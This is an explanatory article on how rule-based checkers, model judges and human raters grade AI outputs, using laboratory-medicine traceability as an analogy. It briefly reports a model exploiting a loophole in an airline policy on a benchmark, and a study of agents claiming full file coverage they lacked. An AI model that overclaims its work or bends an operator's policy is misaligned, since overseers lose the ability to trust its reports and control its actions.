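# Ranking rule-based checks, model judges and human raters in AI evaluation

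## Who or what decides that an AI's answer is right?

Evaluating an AI system means giving it a task and having a grader judge the output. The three common kinds of grader are a program that applies fixed rules, another AI model, and a person. Their verdicts determine the scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare systems. Developers also use these verdicts to decide whether to release a model, and many use them as a reward in training. The three kinds of grader often disagree about the same output, and it is not obvious whose verdict should count for more.

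### One answer, three graders

In one word problem, a film starts at 19:10 and ends at 22:10, and the task is to find its length. The answer key lists "3 hours", and a model's final answer is "180 minutes".

A rule-based check is a program that gives a verdict by fixed rules. For a problem like this one, it usually takes the final answer and the key as text and tests whether they count as equal. A plain text comparison rejects "180 minutes". A more elaborate program that can simplify algebra or convert fractions to decimals also rejects it, unless it has a rule for units of time. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, use this same pair of answers to illustrate how such programs reject correct responses, along with a geometrical pair, 0.5π and 90°. Running the check takes almost no computation, but writing the rules takes time and knowledge of the subject. The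 same software always returns the same verdict on the same output, so it repeats any mistaken rejection.

A model judge is an AI model that marks another model's output. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) gives the judge's minimum input as the task and the answer. Many evaluators add a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria). A competent judge that has the reference answer will very probably accept "180 minutes", since the conversion is trivial and nobody has to anticipate it. Calling a model for each verdict costs more than running a few lines of code and much less than an expert's time.

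A model judge may give different verdicts on the same input, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. How often this happens depends heavily on the judge and the question. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 cases in which an AI agent had not covered all the files in its task. The judge was asked eight times per case whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or claimed full coverage, and all eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases. Open-ended chat answers are harder to judge consistently. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models pick the better of two good answers, 50 times for each pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed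 from the judge's own majority verdict. Setting the models' randomness to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

Human raters range from paid non-specialists to experts in the field. Almost any adult would accept the answer "180 minutes" within seconds, but judging a long professional document takes expertise and much more time. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts received the original request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgments of legal work. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgment.

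People do not repeat their judgments exactly either. In *From Citations to Contributions*, Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) had authors and other scholars divide credit among the sections of 50 research papers, then do it again later. The section given the most credit was the same both times for 74% of the papers, compared with 92% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the task twice. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn against reading this as greater accuracy, since a model can repeat the same bias in every run. The warning applies even more to the rule-based check, which wrongly rejects "180 minutes" every time.

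### What a verdict is about

Whether a verdict is right depends on its target, the property that the evaluator wants to establish. In the film problem, the natural target is whether the answer states the right duration, so the text comparison is wrong to reject "180 minutes". Suppose instead that the question ended with "Answer in hours" and the evaluator wanted to know whether the model follows instructions. With the same output and graders, the rejection would be correct, and a judge that accepted "180 minutes" as equivalent would be wrong.

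Two graders can disagree because they are judging the same thing and at least one is wrong, or because they are judging different things. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, has an example of the second case. A coding agent must fix a security hole that lets people log in with an empty password. Automated tests check whether the repaired program refuses empty passwords, while a model judge uses a rubric to grade the quality of the code. If a patch passes the tests but does badly on the rubric, it works but is poorly written, and the two results don't conflict. The guide also describes a booking agent that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". A grader that receives only the conversation may accept that statement, but the traveller cares whether the reservation exists, which a query to the airline's database establishes.

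Problems arise when a written test doesn't match what it is meant to measure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem from the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic thinks it found the customer a better solution. The grader was wrong if the test was meant to measure how well the model serves the customer. But failing the model is at least defensible if it was supposed to apply the policy as the airline intended, and an airline might well prefer that reading.

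Experts disagree with each other on some targets. In GDPval, two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts could consider structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. Some of their disagreement must come from mistakes and some from different standards for good work, but we can't tell how much comes from each using the agreement rate alone.

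### Counting a grader's errors

Once the target property is fixed, a grader can still wrongly pass an output that lacks it (a false acceptance) or wrongly fail one that has it (a false rejection). The table below sorts 100 invented outputs by whether they have the property and whether one grader passed them.

| Invented data | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 51 | 4 | 55 |
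| Grader fails | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The grader makes nine false rejections and four false acceptances. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes, here 51 of 60, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. Precision is the share of passed outputs that are truly good, here 51 of 55, or about 0.93. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as a coin toss.

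Precision depends on the outputs as well as the grader. Suppose the same grader marks 100 outputs from a weaker system, of which only 20 are good. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it passes 17 of the 20 good outputs and 8 of the 80 bad ones. Its precision drops to 17 of 25, or 0.68, so nearly a third of the outputs it passes are bad.

For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a judge for comparing systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.875 for the invented grader. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues base their recommendation on J because they show that the difference a grader measures between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J. In the invented example, the two systems really succeed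 60% and 20% of the time, a gap of 40 points. The grader passes 55% and 25% of their outputs, a gap of 30 points, which is 0.75 times the true gap.

The choice of measure can reverse a decision about which judge to use. Collot and colleagues describe two judges looking for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contained one. The first judge detected 76% of the violations (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses (its specificity). The second detected 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, by 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses are harmless. The first has the higher J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, by 0.61 to 0.49.

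J gives equal weight to the two error rates, which suits comparing systems but may not suit many other purposes. Someone who uses every passed output without further checks will care more about precision. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), for example, used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether a model's written explanation of a picture was based on things actually in the picture, and compared its verdicts with the majority vote of human raters on 300 items. The human majority accepted 96.4% of the explanations that the judge accepted. In 78.6% of the disagreements, the judge had rejected an explanation that the human majority accepted. Measured against those raters, a pass from this judge is strong evidence that an explanation is sound, but its rejections are worth rechecking.

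All these calculations assume that the "truly good" and "truly bad" columns are already filled in. In practice the evaluator needs a better grader to fill them in, much as a medical laboratory checks its routine tests against a slower reference method. When neither of two graders is clearly better, evaluators usually report how far they agree. Cohen's kappa takes the share of cases on which two graders agree and subtracts the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. It then divides the result by the largest value this difference could reach, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority preference on 76% of the questions, but they would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa was only 0.51.

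A high kappa doesn't prove that two graders are right, since they can make the same mistake. Collot and colleagues add that kappa can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare, even if the grader handles the rare cases well.

### Several graders in one benchmark

Few current evaluations of AI agents use only one kind of grader. Sometimes a program checks the easy part and another grader handles the rest. In the study of overclaiming, code used the agent's logs to identify which files it had opened, and only the runs with gaps went to the model judge.

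The 600-task benchmark in *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents that operate a computer cope with false or outdated reports from other agents. It combines programmatic checks and a model judge within a single task. Of its 3,284 scored checks, 1,147 (34.9%) are programmatic and 2,137 (65.1%) go to the model judge. In one task, a manager presses the agent to grant access to a billing dataset and insists that the approvals are in order, but a screenshot shows that two of the three do not match. Three of the task's eight checks are programmatic. One searches the log for evidence that the agent opened the screenshot, and two search the approval records for the right resource name. The model judge grades the other five, which involve questions such as whether the agent told the manager about the mismatch and refused the premature request.

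An agent passes a task only if it satisfies every required check, so one false rejection by the judge makes an otherwise perfect run fail. This rule also helps explain why GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 15 models, satisfied 66.8% of the checks in an average task but passed only 28.7% of tasks.

Lai and colleagues decided each of the judge's verdicts by majority vote over three samples, and 97.5% of the votes were unanimous. Reversing all the split votes in the least favourable direction changed no model's pass rate by more than 2.33 percentage points. They also had other frontier models repeat the grading and got nearly identical rankings. They ran no human study of the judge, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their figures bound how much the judge's inconsistency could have changed the results, but would not reveal an error that the judge makes in all three samples and that other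 models share.

The benchmark also shows how graders can agree about systems while measuring different things. The programmatic checks and the judge's checks rank the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But finding the decisive visual evidence, which code verifies, has almost no correlation (0.02) with resolving the conflict, which the judge marks. An evaluator who dropped the judge to save money might get roughly the same ranking, but would no longer know whether an agent had resolved the conflict in any particular task.

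### One output or a total score

Suppose the rule-based check rejects "180 minutes" and the model judge accepts it. If the developer needs to know whether the answer is right, someone has to check it against the question and the target. The graders' past error rates can suggest which verdict is more likely to be right, but they cannot establish that it is right in this case.

Estimating what share of 10,000 answers is right is in one respect easier than judging each answer correctly. The grader in the invented table passes 55 outputs when 60 are good, because it rejects nine good ones and passes four bad ones. A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct that total without knowing which outputs it misjudged.

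## How does laboratory medicine decide which measurement to trust?

Hospital laboratories have a version of the "180 minutes" problem. Several companies sell tests for the same substance, the tests work differently, and one blood sample can get a different number from each. If a diagnosis depends on the number, somebody has to decide which test to trust.

Laboratories decide which measurement to trust by tracing results back to a common reference. Rigo-Bonnin, Díaz-Troyano and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion*, give the definition of traceability that measurement specialists use. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. Calibrating an instrument means setting it with samples of known value.

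### From a definition to a patient's result

The international standard for these chains in medical testing is ISO 17511:2020. A chain starts with a definition of the measurand, the quantity the laboratory intends to measure. "Glucose" is too vague, because a proper definition names the fluid (such as blood or urine), the substance, the kind of quantity (such as mass per litre) and the unit. For an enzyme, it may also need the temperature, which affects how fast the enzyme works. Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues point out that a loose definition adds uncertainty that is hard to estimate. Better instruments further down the chain can't remove that uncertainty.

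The reference measurement procedure comes after the definition and is a slow, thoroughly studied method that follows it as closely as possible. National metrology institutes and specialised reference laboratories develop and run these procedures. They also produce certified reference materials, which are samples with an assigned value and a stated uncertainty. Procedures and materials alternate down the chain, with a procedure assigning a value to a material that then calibrates the next procedure.

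The manufacturer of a test is responsible for the middle of the chain. It uses a reference material or procedure to assign a value to its own working calibrator, then uses that calibrator to assign values to the ones it sells. The hospital laboratory sets its analyser with one of these and then measures patients' samples. ISO 15189:2022, the accreditation standard for medical laboratories, requires the laboratory to maintain the traceability of its results. But the laboratory depends on the manufacturer for information about the upper links, and Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) complain in *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability* that manufacturers often supply too little.

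Some chains go further than others. Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues traced ten common clinical laboratory tests. The chain for potassium reaches the International System of Units. For one liver enzyme, the chain ends at a procedure that an international federation agreed on, and for thyroid-stimulating hormone, at a preparation from the World Health Organization (WHO). For the antipsychotic drug clozapine, it ends at calibrators that a hospital made by weighing out the pure drug.

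Uncertainty accumulates on the way down. The stated uncertainty of the calibrator in the kit already includes everything from the links above it. The laboratory adds its own imprecision, which it estimates from how much its results for the same control material vary over several months. If there is no significant bias, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the two squares:

*u* = √(*u*²(calibrator) + *u*²(imprecision))

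For the liver enzyme, at a level of 23.4 units per litre, the calibrator contributed 0.53 and the imprecision 1.15, for a combined uncertainty of 1.27. Laboratories usually double this figure to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. That gives ±2.5 units, or 10.8% of the result, against a limit of 11.5%. The two parts are squared before they are added, so the larger one accounts for most of the total, and halving the calibrator's uncertainty would reduce the total by only about 7%.

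Correcting a bias also adds uncertainty. When Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues measured a certified material for sirolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection, their average was 0.63 nanomoles per litre away from the certified value of 10.64. This was slightly more than twice the uncertainty of the bias, their threshold for treating it as real, so they applied a correction factor to every result. The factor removes the bias but adds the uncertainty of the certified value, which was 0.30. For samples at about 4.3 nanomoles per litre, the doubled uncertainty rose from about 15% of the result to almost 21%, just below the limit of 21.2%.

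### Closeness to the definition

A method's place in the chain depends on how closely it follows the definition of the quantity, not on its cost, speed or repeatability. Laboratories measure a control material every day to check that the analyser is stable, and Cheng and colleagues put these results at the bottom of the chain, level with patients' results. A control that gives the same value every morning shows that the analyser hasn't drifted, but the value could have been wrong from the start. They conclude that laboratories should use daily controls only to monitor precision.

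A reference method can be noisier than the routine methods ranked below it. *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* (Weykamp, John and colleagues, 2008) describes a network of 14 reference laboratories for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. Under the network's rules, a value from a single reference laboratory could have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of up to 3%, while the strictest published goal for routine laboratories was 2%. The network kept its method at the top of the chain and had all the laboratories assign values jointly, which lowered the maximum to 0.9%. Averaging their results works because much of the variation is random, but it would not remove an error that all the laboratories shared.

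### One blood test, two scales

Glucose in the blood gradually attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c is a form of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and its share of total haemoglobin reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous one to three months.

The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) began aligning American HbA1c tests in 1996. According to AACC's *Pearls and nuances related to HbA1c testing*, no higher-order reference method or material existed then, so the NGSP aligned the tests with the method from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large study that had linked HbA1c to the long-term damage diabetes causes. Japan and Sweden ran similar programmes with other methods and got different numbers.

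The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) instead started by defining HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose stably attached to the first amino acid of the beta chain. In the reference method, as NGSP describes it, an enzyme cuts the haemoglobin into fragments, and the laboratory measures how many of the fragments from that end of the chain carry glucose. The calibrators are mixtures of pure HbA1c and pure haemoglobin without glucose, so their correct values can be calculated from the weighed amounts. The network still measures each new batch as a check. Weykamp and colleagues report that it rejected one batch out of ten, in which a measured value differed from the calculated one by three times the permitted amount.

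The new method gave lower numbers than the old ones. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* has the equation that connects the two scales:

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

The American Diabetes Association's threshold for diagnosing diabetes is an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol. That means 48 molecules per thousand, or 4.8% by the strict definition. Converting to the American scale involves multiplying 48 by 0.09148 and adding 2.152, which gives 6.543, or about 6.5%. The corresponding equations for Japan and Sweden give 6.2% and 5.6% for the same blood.

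The older methods measured something slightly different from true HbA1c. They separated molecules by electric charge, and *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* explains that they could not distinguish true HbA1c from other products. Weykamp's review of the test, *HbA1c*, names two of these: haemoglobin with a different chemical group attached, and an unstable early form of HbA1c. Later instruments separate these products from HbA1c well, but their results are still adjusted to the old scale for consistency.

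Repeated comparisons of the old methods with each other could not have shown which scale was closer to the definition. The American method was highly consistent, with a median correlation of 0.9990 with the IFCC method across 12 rounds of comparison between 2001 and 2006. A sample at 53 mmol/mol corresponded to 7.00% whether Weykamp and colleagues used the first four rounds or all twelve. But 53 mmol/mol equals 5.3%, so the American figure was 1.7 points too high by the IFCC's definition throughout.

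The old scale stayed in use alongside the better-defined one because doctors had treatment targets from clinical trials that used the old numbers. In 2007 the IFCC and the main diabetes organisations agreed that the IFCC method was the only valid anchor, but that laboratories should report both scales. ADEA's *HbA1c Reporting Information Sheet* (2009), written for Australian diabetes educators, explains that the new unit, mmol/mol, was meant to stop people confusing the two. Converting a result slightly increases its uncertainty, from 0.42 to 0.47 at 53 mmol/mol, according to Mosca, Branca and colleagues (2010) in *Recommendations for the implementation of international standardization of glycated hemoglobin in Italy*.

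A measurement's high place in the chain doesn't show that the quantity it measures is the one that matters to the patient. Red blood cells normally live for about 120 days. If someone's cells die sooner, glucose has less time to attach to them, and the HbA1c result is lower than their blood sugar would normally produce. Weykamp notes that a result of 43 mmol/mol can mean a high risk of diabetes in such a person and a low risk in someone whose cells live longer. Even a perfect HbA1c measurement would have this problem, just as a perfectly accurate test suite can be a poor guide to whether a patch is fit to merge.

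### When there is no reference method

Laboratories can't build a full traceability chain for anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH). Doctors measure it to assess infertility and to predict how a woman's ovaries will respond to fertility treatment. It is a large protein with sugars attached in ways that chemists have not fully described, so even its molecular mass is uncertain.

Laboratories report anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH) in nanograms per millilitre, but the origin of the "nanogram of AMH" is unclear, according to Ferguson, Hockley and colleagues (2020) in *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone*. Nobody published how the developers of the first tests assigned mass values to their standards. Later manufacturers measured patients' samples with whichever test led the market and calibrated their own tests to match. After more than 15 years of this, nobody knows whether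 a reported nanogram of AMH is still the same amount as it was in the first tests.

The WHO organised a study to produce a common reference. Seven laboratories used 21 combinations of method and instrument to measure identical ampoules of freeze-dried AMH. Estimates of the content from the 16 combinations that gave valid data ranged from 282 to 1,157 nanograms. Ferguson and colleagues calculated an average that gives less weight to outliers, and the WHO adopted the result, 489 nanograms, as the official content.

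Weykamp calls this kind of alignment harmonisation. It makes methods agree with a chosen comparison point, whereas standardisation ties them to a reference method of higher rank. Harmonisation helps a patient who changes hospitals, because results from the two hospitals become comparable. But the figure of 489 nanograms comes from agreement between methods, so it still includes any error that most of them share.

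The methods agreed much better on relative amounts. The laboratories also received an ampoule with roughly half as much AMH, without being told about the difference. On average they found 0.53 times as much AMH in it as in the main ampoule, and the methods varied by only 12% on this ratio, compared with 42% on the absolute content. Similarly, AI graders can rank systems alike but pass very different shares of each system's outputs.

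### Reference samples that differ from real ones

A common calibrator should remove disagreements about absolute amounts, but only if each method responds to it as it does to patients' samples, a property called commutability. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, stress that commutability always concerns a particular pair of methods. For example, one method may detect a protein by its folded shape, while another cuts the protein up and measures a fragment. If processing the calibrator damages the protein's shape but not the fragment, the methods can agree on patients' blood but disagree on the calibrator.

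Calibrating with such a material makes results worse. Suppose that a routine test is accurate on patients' blood but detects only 80% of the substance in the reference material. A laboratory that calibrates the test with this material will multiply every result by 1.25 to get the correct value for the material. Every patient's result will then be 25% too high, even though the documented chain looks complete. The AMH ampoule was commutable for six of the 16 methods, partly so for three, and not for the other seven.

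Laboratories test for commutability by measuring the reference material and real samples with two methods and checking whether the methods differ by the same amount on both. Linsinger and colleagues did this for three materials containing metals in blood. The producers had broken open the blood cells, added calcium and metals, and freeze-dried the result, any of which might have changed the methods' readings. The team measured 42 clinical samples and 18 reference samples in random order. Most combinations of metal, material and method gave inconclusive results, and one of the lead comparisons clearly failed.

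They set their limit in advance, at three-eighths of the uncertainty that users of the test can tolerate. An older rule accepted a material if its results fell within the normal scatter of results from patients' samples. Linsinger and colleagues object that if the scatter is large, almost any material passes. Collections of marked AI outputs can also fail to be commutable, if a grader responds to them differently than it does to the outputs it grades in use.

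### How much error is acceptable

Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues list three bases for deciding how much uncertainty to tolerate: the effect on patients' outcomes, how much the quantity naturally varies in people, and what good current methods can achieve. They say the choice is a matter of consensus and is up to the laboratory, unless a country sets legal limits. Their own limits, based on current methods, range from 0.4% for the pH (acidity) of blood to 22% for low levels of bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears.

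Mosca and colleagues based their limit for total error in HbA1c measurements on the clinical decision. In the trial behind the American scale, patients with good control of their blood sugar had values below 7%, and patients with poor control had values above 8%. A patient whose true value is 7.5% belongs in neither group, but an error of more than 0.5 points could put the patient in one. Since 0.5 is 6.7% of 7.5, the researchers set the limit at 6.7%.

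A laboratory can stay within this limit with different combinations of bias and variation. A coefficient of variation of 3% allows a bias of up to 1.8%, while a coefficient of 1% allows up to 5.1%. Mosca and colleagues recommend keeping the long-term variation to 2% or less. An AI developer could set a limit by the same method. If the choice between two systems depends on a difference of two points, a grader that could favour one of them by five points is not accurate enough, even if it performs well on average.

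### How far the analogy holds

Laboratories now use machine learning too, and *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) compares the two kinds of traceability chain. It matches each part of ISO 17511 with a part of the process that produces and runs a model, but describes the matches as functional and warns against treating them as equivalences.

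| Laboratory chain | Nearest match in machine learning | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference procedure | Definition of the target, instructions for labelling, or adjudication | It is a reference procedure only if a higher-order measurement assigns the target value |
| Certified reference material | Curated dataset | The dataset does not pass assigned values down a series of calibrations |
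| Manufacturer's procedure and calibrator | Training and tuning | A better fit to the data does not replace calibration |
| Routine measuring system | The finished model in use | Performance can change with the setting, so each site has to check it |
| Chain of calibrations | Records of data, code and model versions | The records show how an output came about, but do not link it to a reference |
| Uncertainty budget | Predicted probabilities and intervals | The right method depends on the task and the data |
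| Comparisons between laboratories | Validation at independent sites | Success at some sites does not guarantee success everywhere |

Li and Plebani write about models that work with laboratory data, but their warnings apply at least as strongly to graders of AI outputs. One warning is that expert labels are often necessary to define a target but are not automatically a higher-order reference. The experts who compared professional work for GDPval agreed only 71% of the time. That puts them closer to the AMH tests than to the HbA1c reference network, and a majority vote among them would be a form of harmonisation. By contrast, if the target is whether a flight reservation exists, querying the airline's database comes very close to the definition. So the best available reference for an AI output may be an inexpensive program, and some targets may have no good reference.

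A certified reference material has an assigned value with a stated uncertainty, which laboratories can carry through to the patient's result. A benchmark's answer key usually comes with no estimate of how many of its answers are wrong. Careful curation makes a dataset more useful, but it does not give the answer key traceability to a reference standard.

If an evaluator saves the model judge's version, its instructions and the rubric, someone else can reconstruct how the judge reached a verdict. Li and Plebani call this algorithmic traceability. It makes errors easier to find, but a fully documented verdict can still be wrong.

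The analogy works best for models that estimate a quantity directly, such as the concentration of a substance from an image. Li and Plebani think the principles of ISO 17511 may be highly relevant to these models, because a laboratory can compare the estimate with a reference measurement. Most graders' verdicts are not direct estimates of a quantity, so the analogy fits them less well.

### Verdicts that have no unit

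"Pass" and "fail" are categories, like blood groups. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* calls such things nominal properties. Its third edition states that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties" and uses "examination" instead. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) report that specialists disagree about this. Publications from the national measurement institutes of the United States and New Zealand favour a broader meaning of "measurement", and the committee preparing the fourth edition was discussing a chapter on nominal properties.

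Some categories are defined by a threshold on a measured quantity. Industrial water passes or fails according to its mercury concentration, and an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol or more counts as diabetes. The traceability chain applies as usual to the measured quantity, and the laboratory can calculate the probability that the true value lies on the other side of the threshold. A test of whether a program finishes within two seconds is similar.

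Other categories are not based on a measured quantity. ISO 33406:2024, a standard for reference materials with qualitative properties, covers categories assigned by comparison with reference data or another material. It advises producers to document which reference they used. The equivalent for a human rating of "helpful" would be to record who judged the answer and under what instructions.

Bilson and colleagues propose expressing the uncertainty of a category as a set of probabilities, one for each possible category. One common way to summarise these is entropy. If *p* is the probability of a pass, the entropy of a pass-or-fail verdict is

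*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when both verdicts are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A probability of 0.6 gives 0.97, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.47. Specialists have not agreed on entropy or any other single measure. All of these measures depend on the probabilities being sound. For example, if a model judge gives a wrong verdict a probability of 0.99, the entropy will still be very low.

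Having no unit also limits what a correction can do. The HbA1c equation works on one patient's result, because a number can move up or down a little. A single "pass" can't. The share of outputs that pass is a number, however, and for the invented grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 it follows an equation of the same form:

Pass rate = 0.75 × true success rate + 0.10

The slope is Youden's J, and the 0.10 is the share of bad outputs that the grader passes. If the grader passes 55% of all outputs, the equation gives a true success rate of 60%. Unlike the HbA1c equation, which a doctor can use for a single patient, this one only works for the overall success rate.

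## When do rule-based checks give the wrong verdict?

An evaluator needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity to correct a pass rate. Researchers have estimated one or both for many rule-based checks. Most of this work concerns answer checkers, which compare a model's final answer with a key, and test suites, which run a model's code and check whether it behaves as expected. Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites both reject correct code and accept a lot of incorrect code.

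### How an answer checker works

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, normalises it by removing differences in form that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and compares it with the key. Suppose the key is 1/2 and the response ends with "The probability is 0.5." A checker that looks for answers in a special format may extract nothing. If normalising leaves the full stop in place, the checker may fail to read "0.5." as a number. Even if both steps work, a plain comparison of text will reject 0.5 because the key is written as 1/2.

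In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without anyone labelling answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 of them from public maths datasets, and rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning. Each checker received the original as the key and the rewrite as the response, so every rejection was an error. Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is supposed to handle.

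| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade: text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

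*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks and their effects, cites this range as evidence that many errors come from the checker's configuration. Two of the four checkers are the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Papers rarely report the settings, so two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

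The table doesn't show which checker is best in practice. About half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, which favors a program designed to strip them out. Real responses vary in other ways. Xin does not claim to estimate the effect on any model's score.

The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite it judged, but crashed on the other 12.7%. A benchmark that records a crash as a fail will mark those correct answers wrong.

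The cascade also accepted some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. Xin changed whole-number answers by one, and the other three checkers rejected all of the altered answers. The cascade rejected them when the correct answer was below 10,000 but accepted every one it judged when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because a difference of one was then within the tolerance. This tolerance is reasonable for a physical measurement but not for a count, such as the number of ways to seat some guests, where an answer that is off by one is wrong.

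### How often checkers reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured checkers' errors on real model answers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets and collected 8,000 responses from four open models. They tested three widely used checkers on the responses of the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each checker's recall, or sensitivity. The last column comes from a separate set of general science questions.

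| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The 86% average recall in Huang and colleagues' summary is for the Verl checker, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers can interpret mathematical notation and did better. But all three had trouble with Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the maths datasets, and two of them rejected more than half of the correct answers to science questions.

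Precision on the maths problems was above 99% in nearly every case, so a pass from one of these checkers is strong evidence that the answer matches the key. The share of wrong answers they catch can be lower than their precision. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right and a checker with a recall of 0.90 passes 720 of them. If its precision is 99%, it also passes about 7 of the 200 wrong answers, so it catches about 96% of them, which is its specificity.

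The reference labels came from another AI model, GPT-4o, which received the question, the key and the extracted answer and decided whether the two answers were equivalent. Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the examples, and GPT-4o agreed closely with them (kappa 0.93). Agreement was slightly lower (0.91) on Skywork-OR1 and the science questions, where the checkers also did worst. GPT-4o's mistakes are probably too rare to explain a recall of 0.78, though they could account for part of the shortfall where recall was 0.95. The labels were also based on the key, so a checker that enforced a wrong key would still be counted as correct.

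Answer keys contain errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected model answers marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training data. On inspection, 16.4% of these answers were right and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Gupta and Joshi also report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, are wrong.

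Recall fell as the answering model got stronger. The Hugging Face checker averaged 0.92 on responses from the two models trained to reason at length, well below its recall on the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers tend to have many written forms. In one example, the key is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model gave the equivalent expression n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The models all had 32 billion parameters or fewer and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

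A checker can rank two models in the wrong order if its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, differs between them. Suppose a weaker model gets 80% of the problems right and the checker accepts 97% of its correct answers, while a stronger model gets 84% right and the checker accepts 92%. If the checker passes no wrong answers, the weaker model scores 77.6% and the stronger one 77.3%. Correcting both scores with the same recall figure would leave them in the wrong order.

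Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit which found that 38.5% of about 226,000 responses rejected by a checker were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. For the invented grader with a sensitivity of 0.85, 20% of rejections are wrong, and 15% of correct answers are rejected.

### How a test suite works

Most code benchmarks rely on tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that users reported to open-source Python projects and that the developers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. One group fails on the old code and should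 pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

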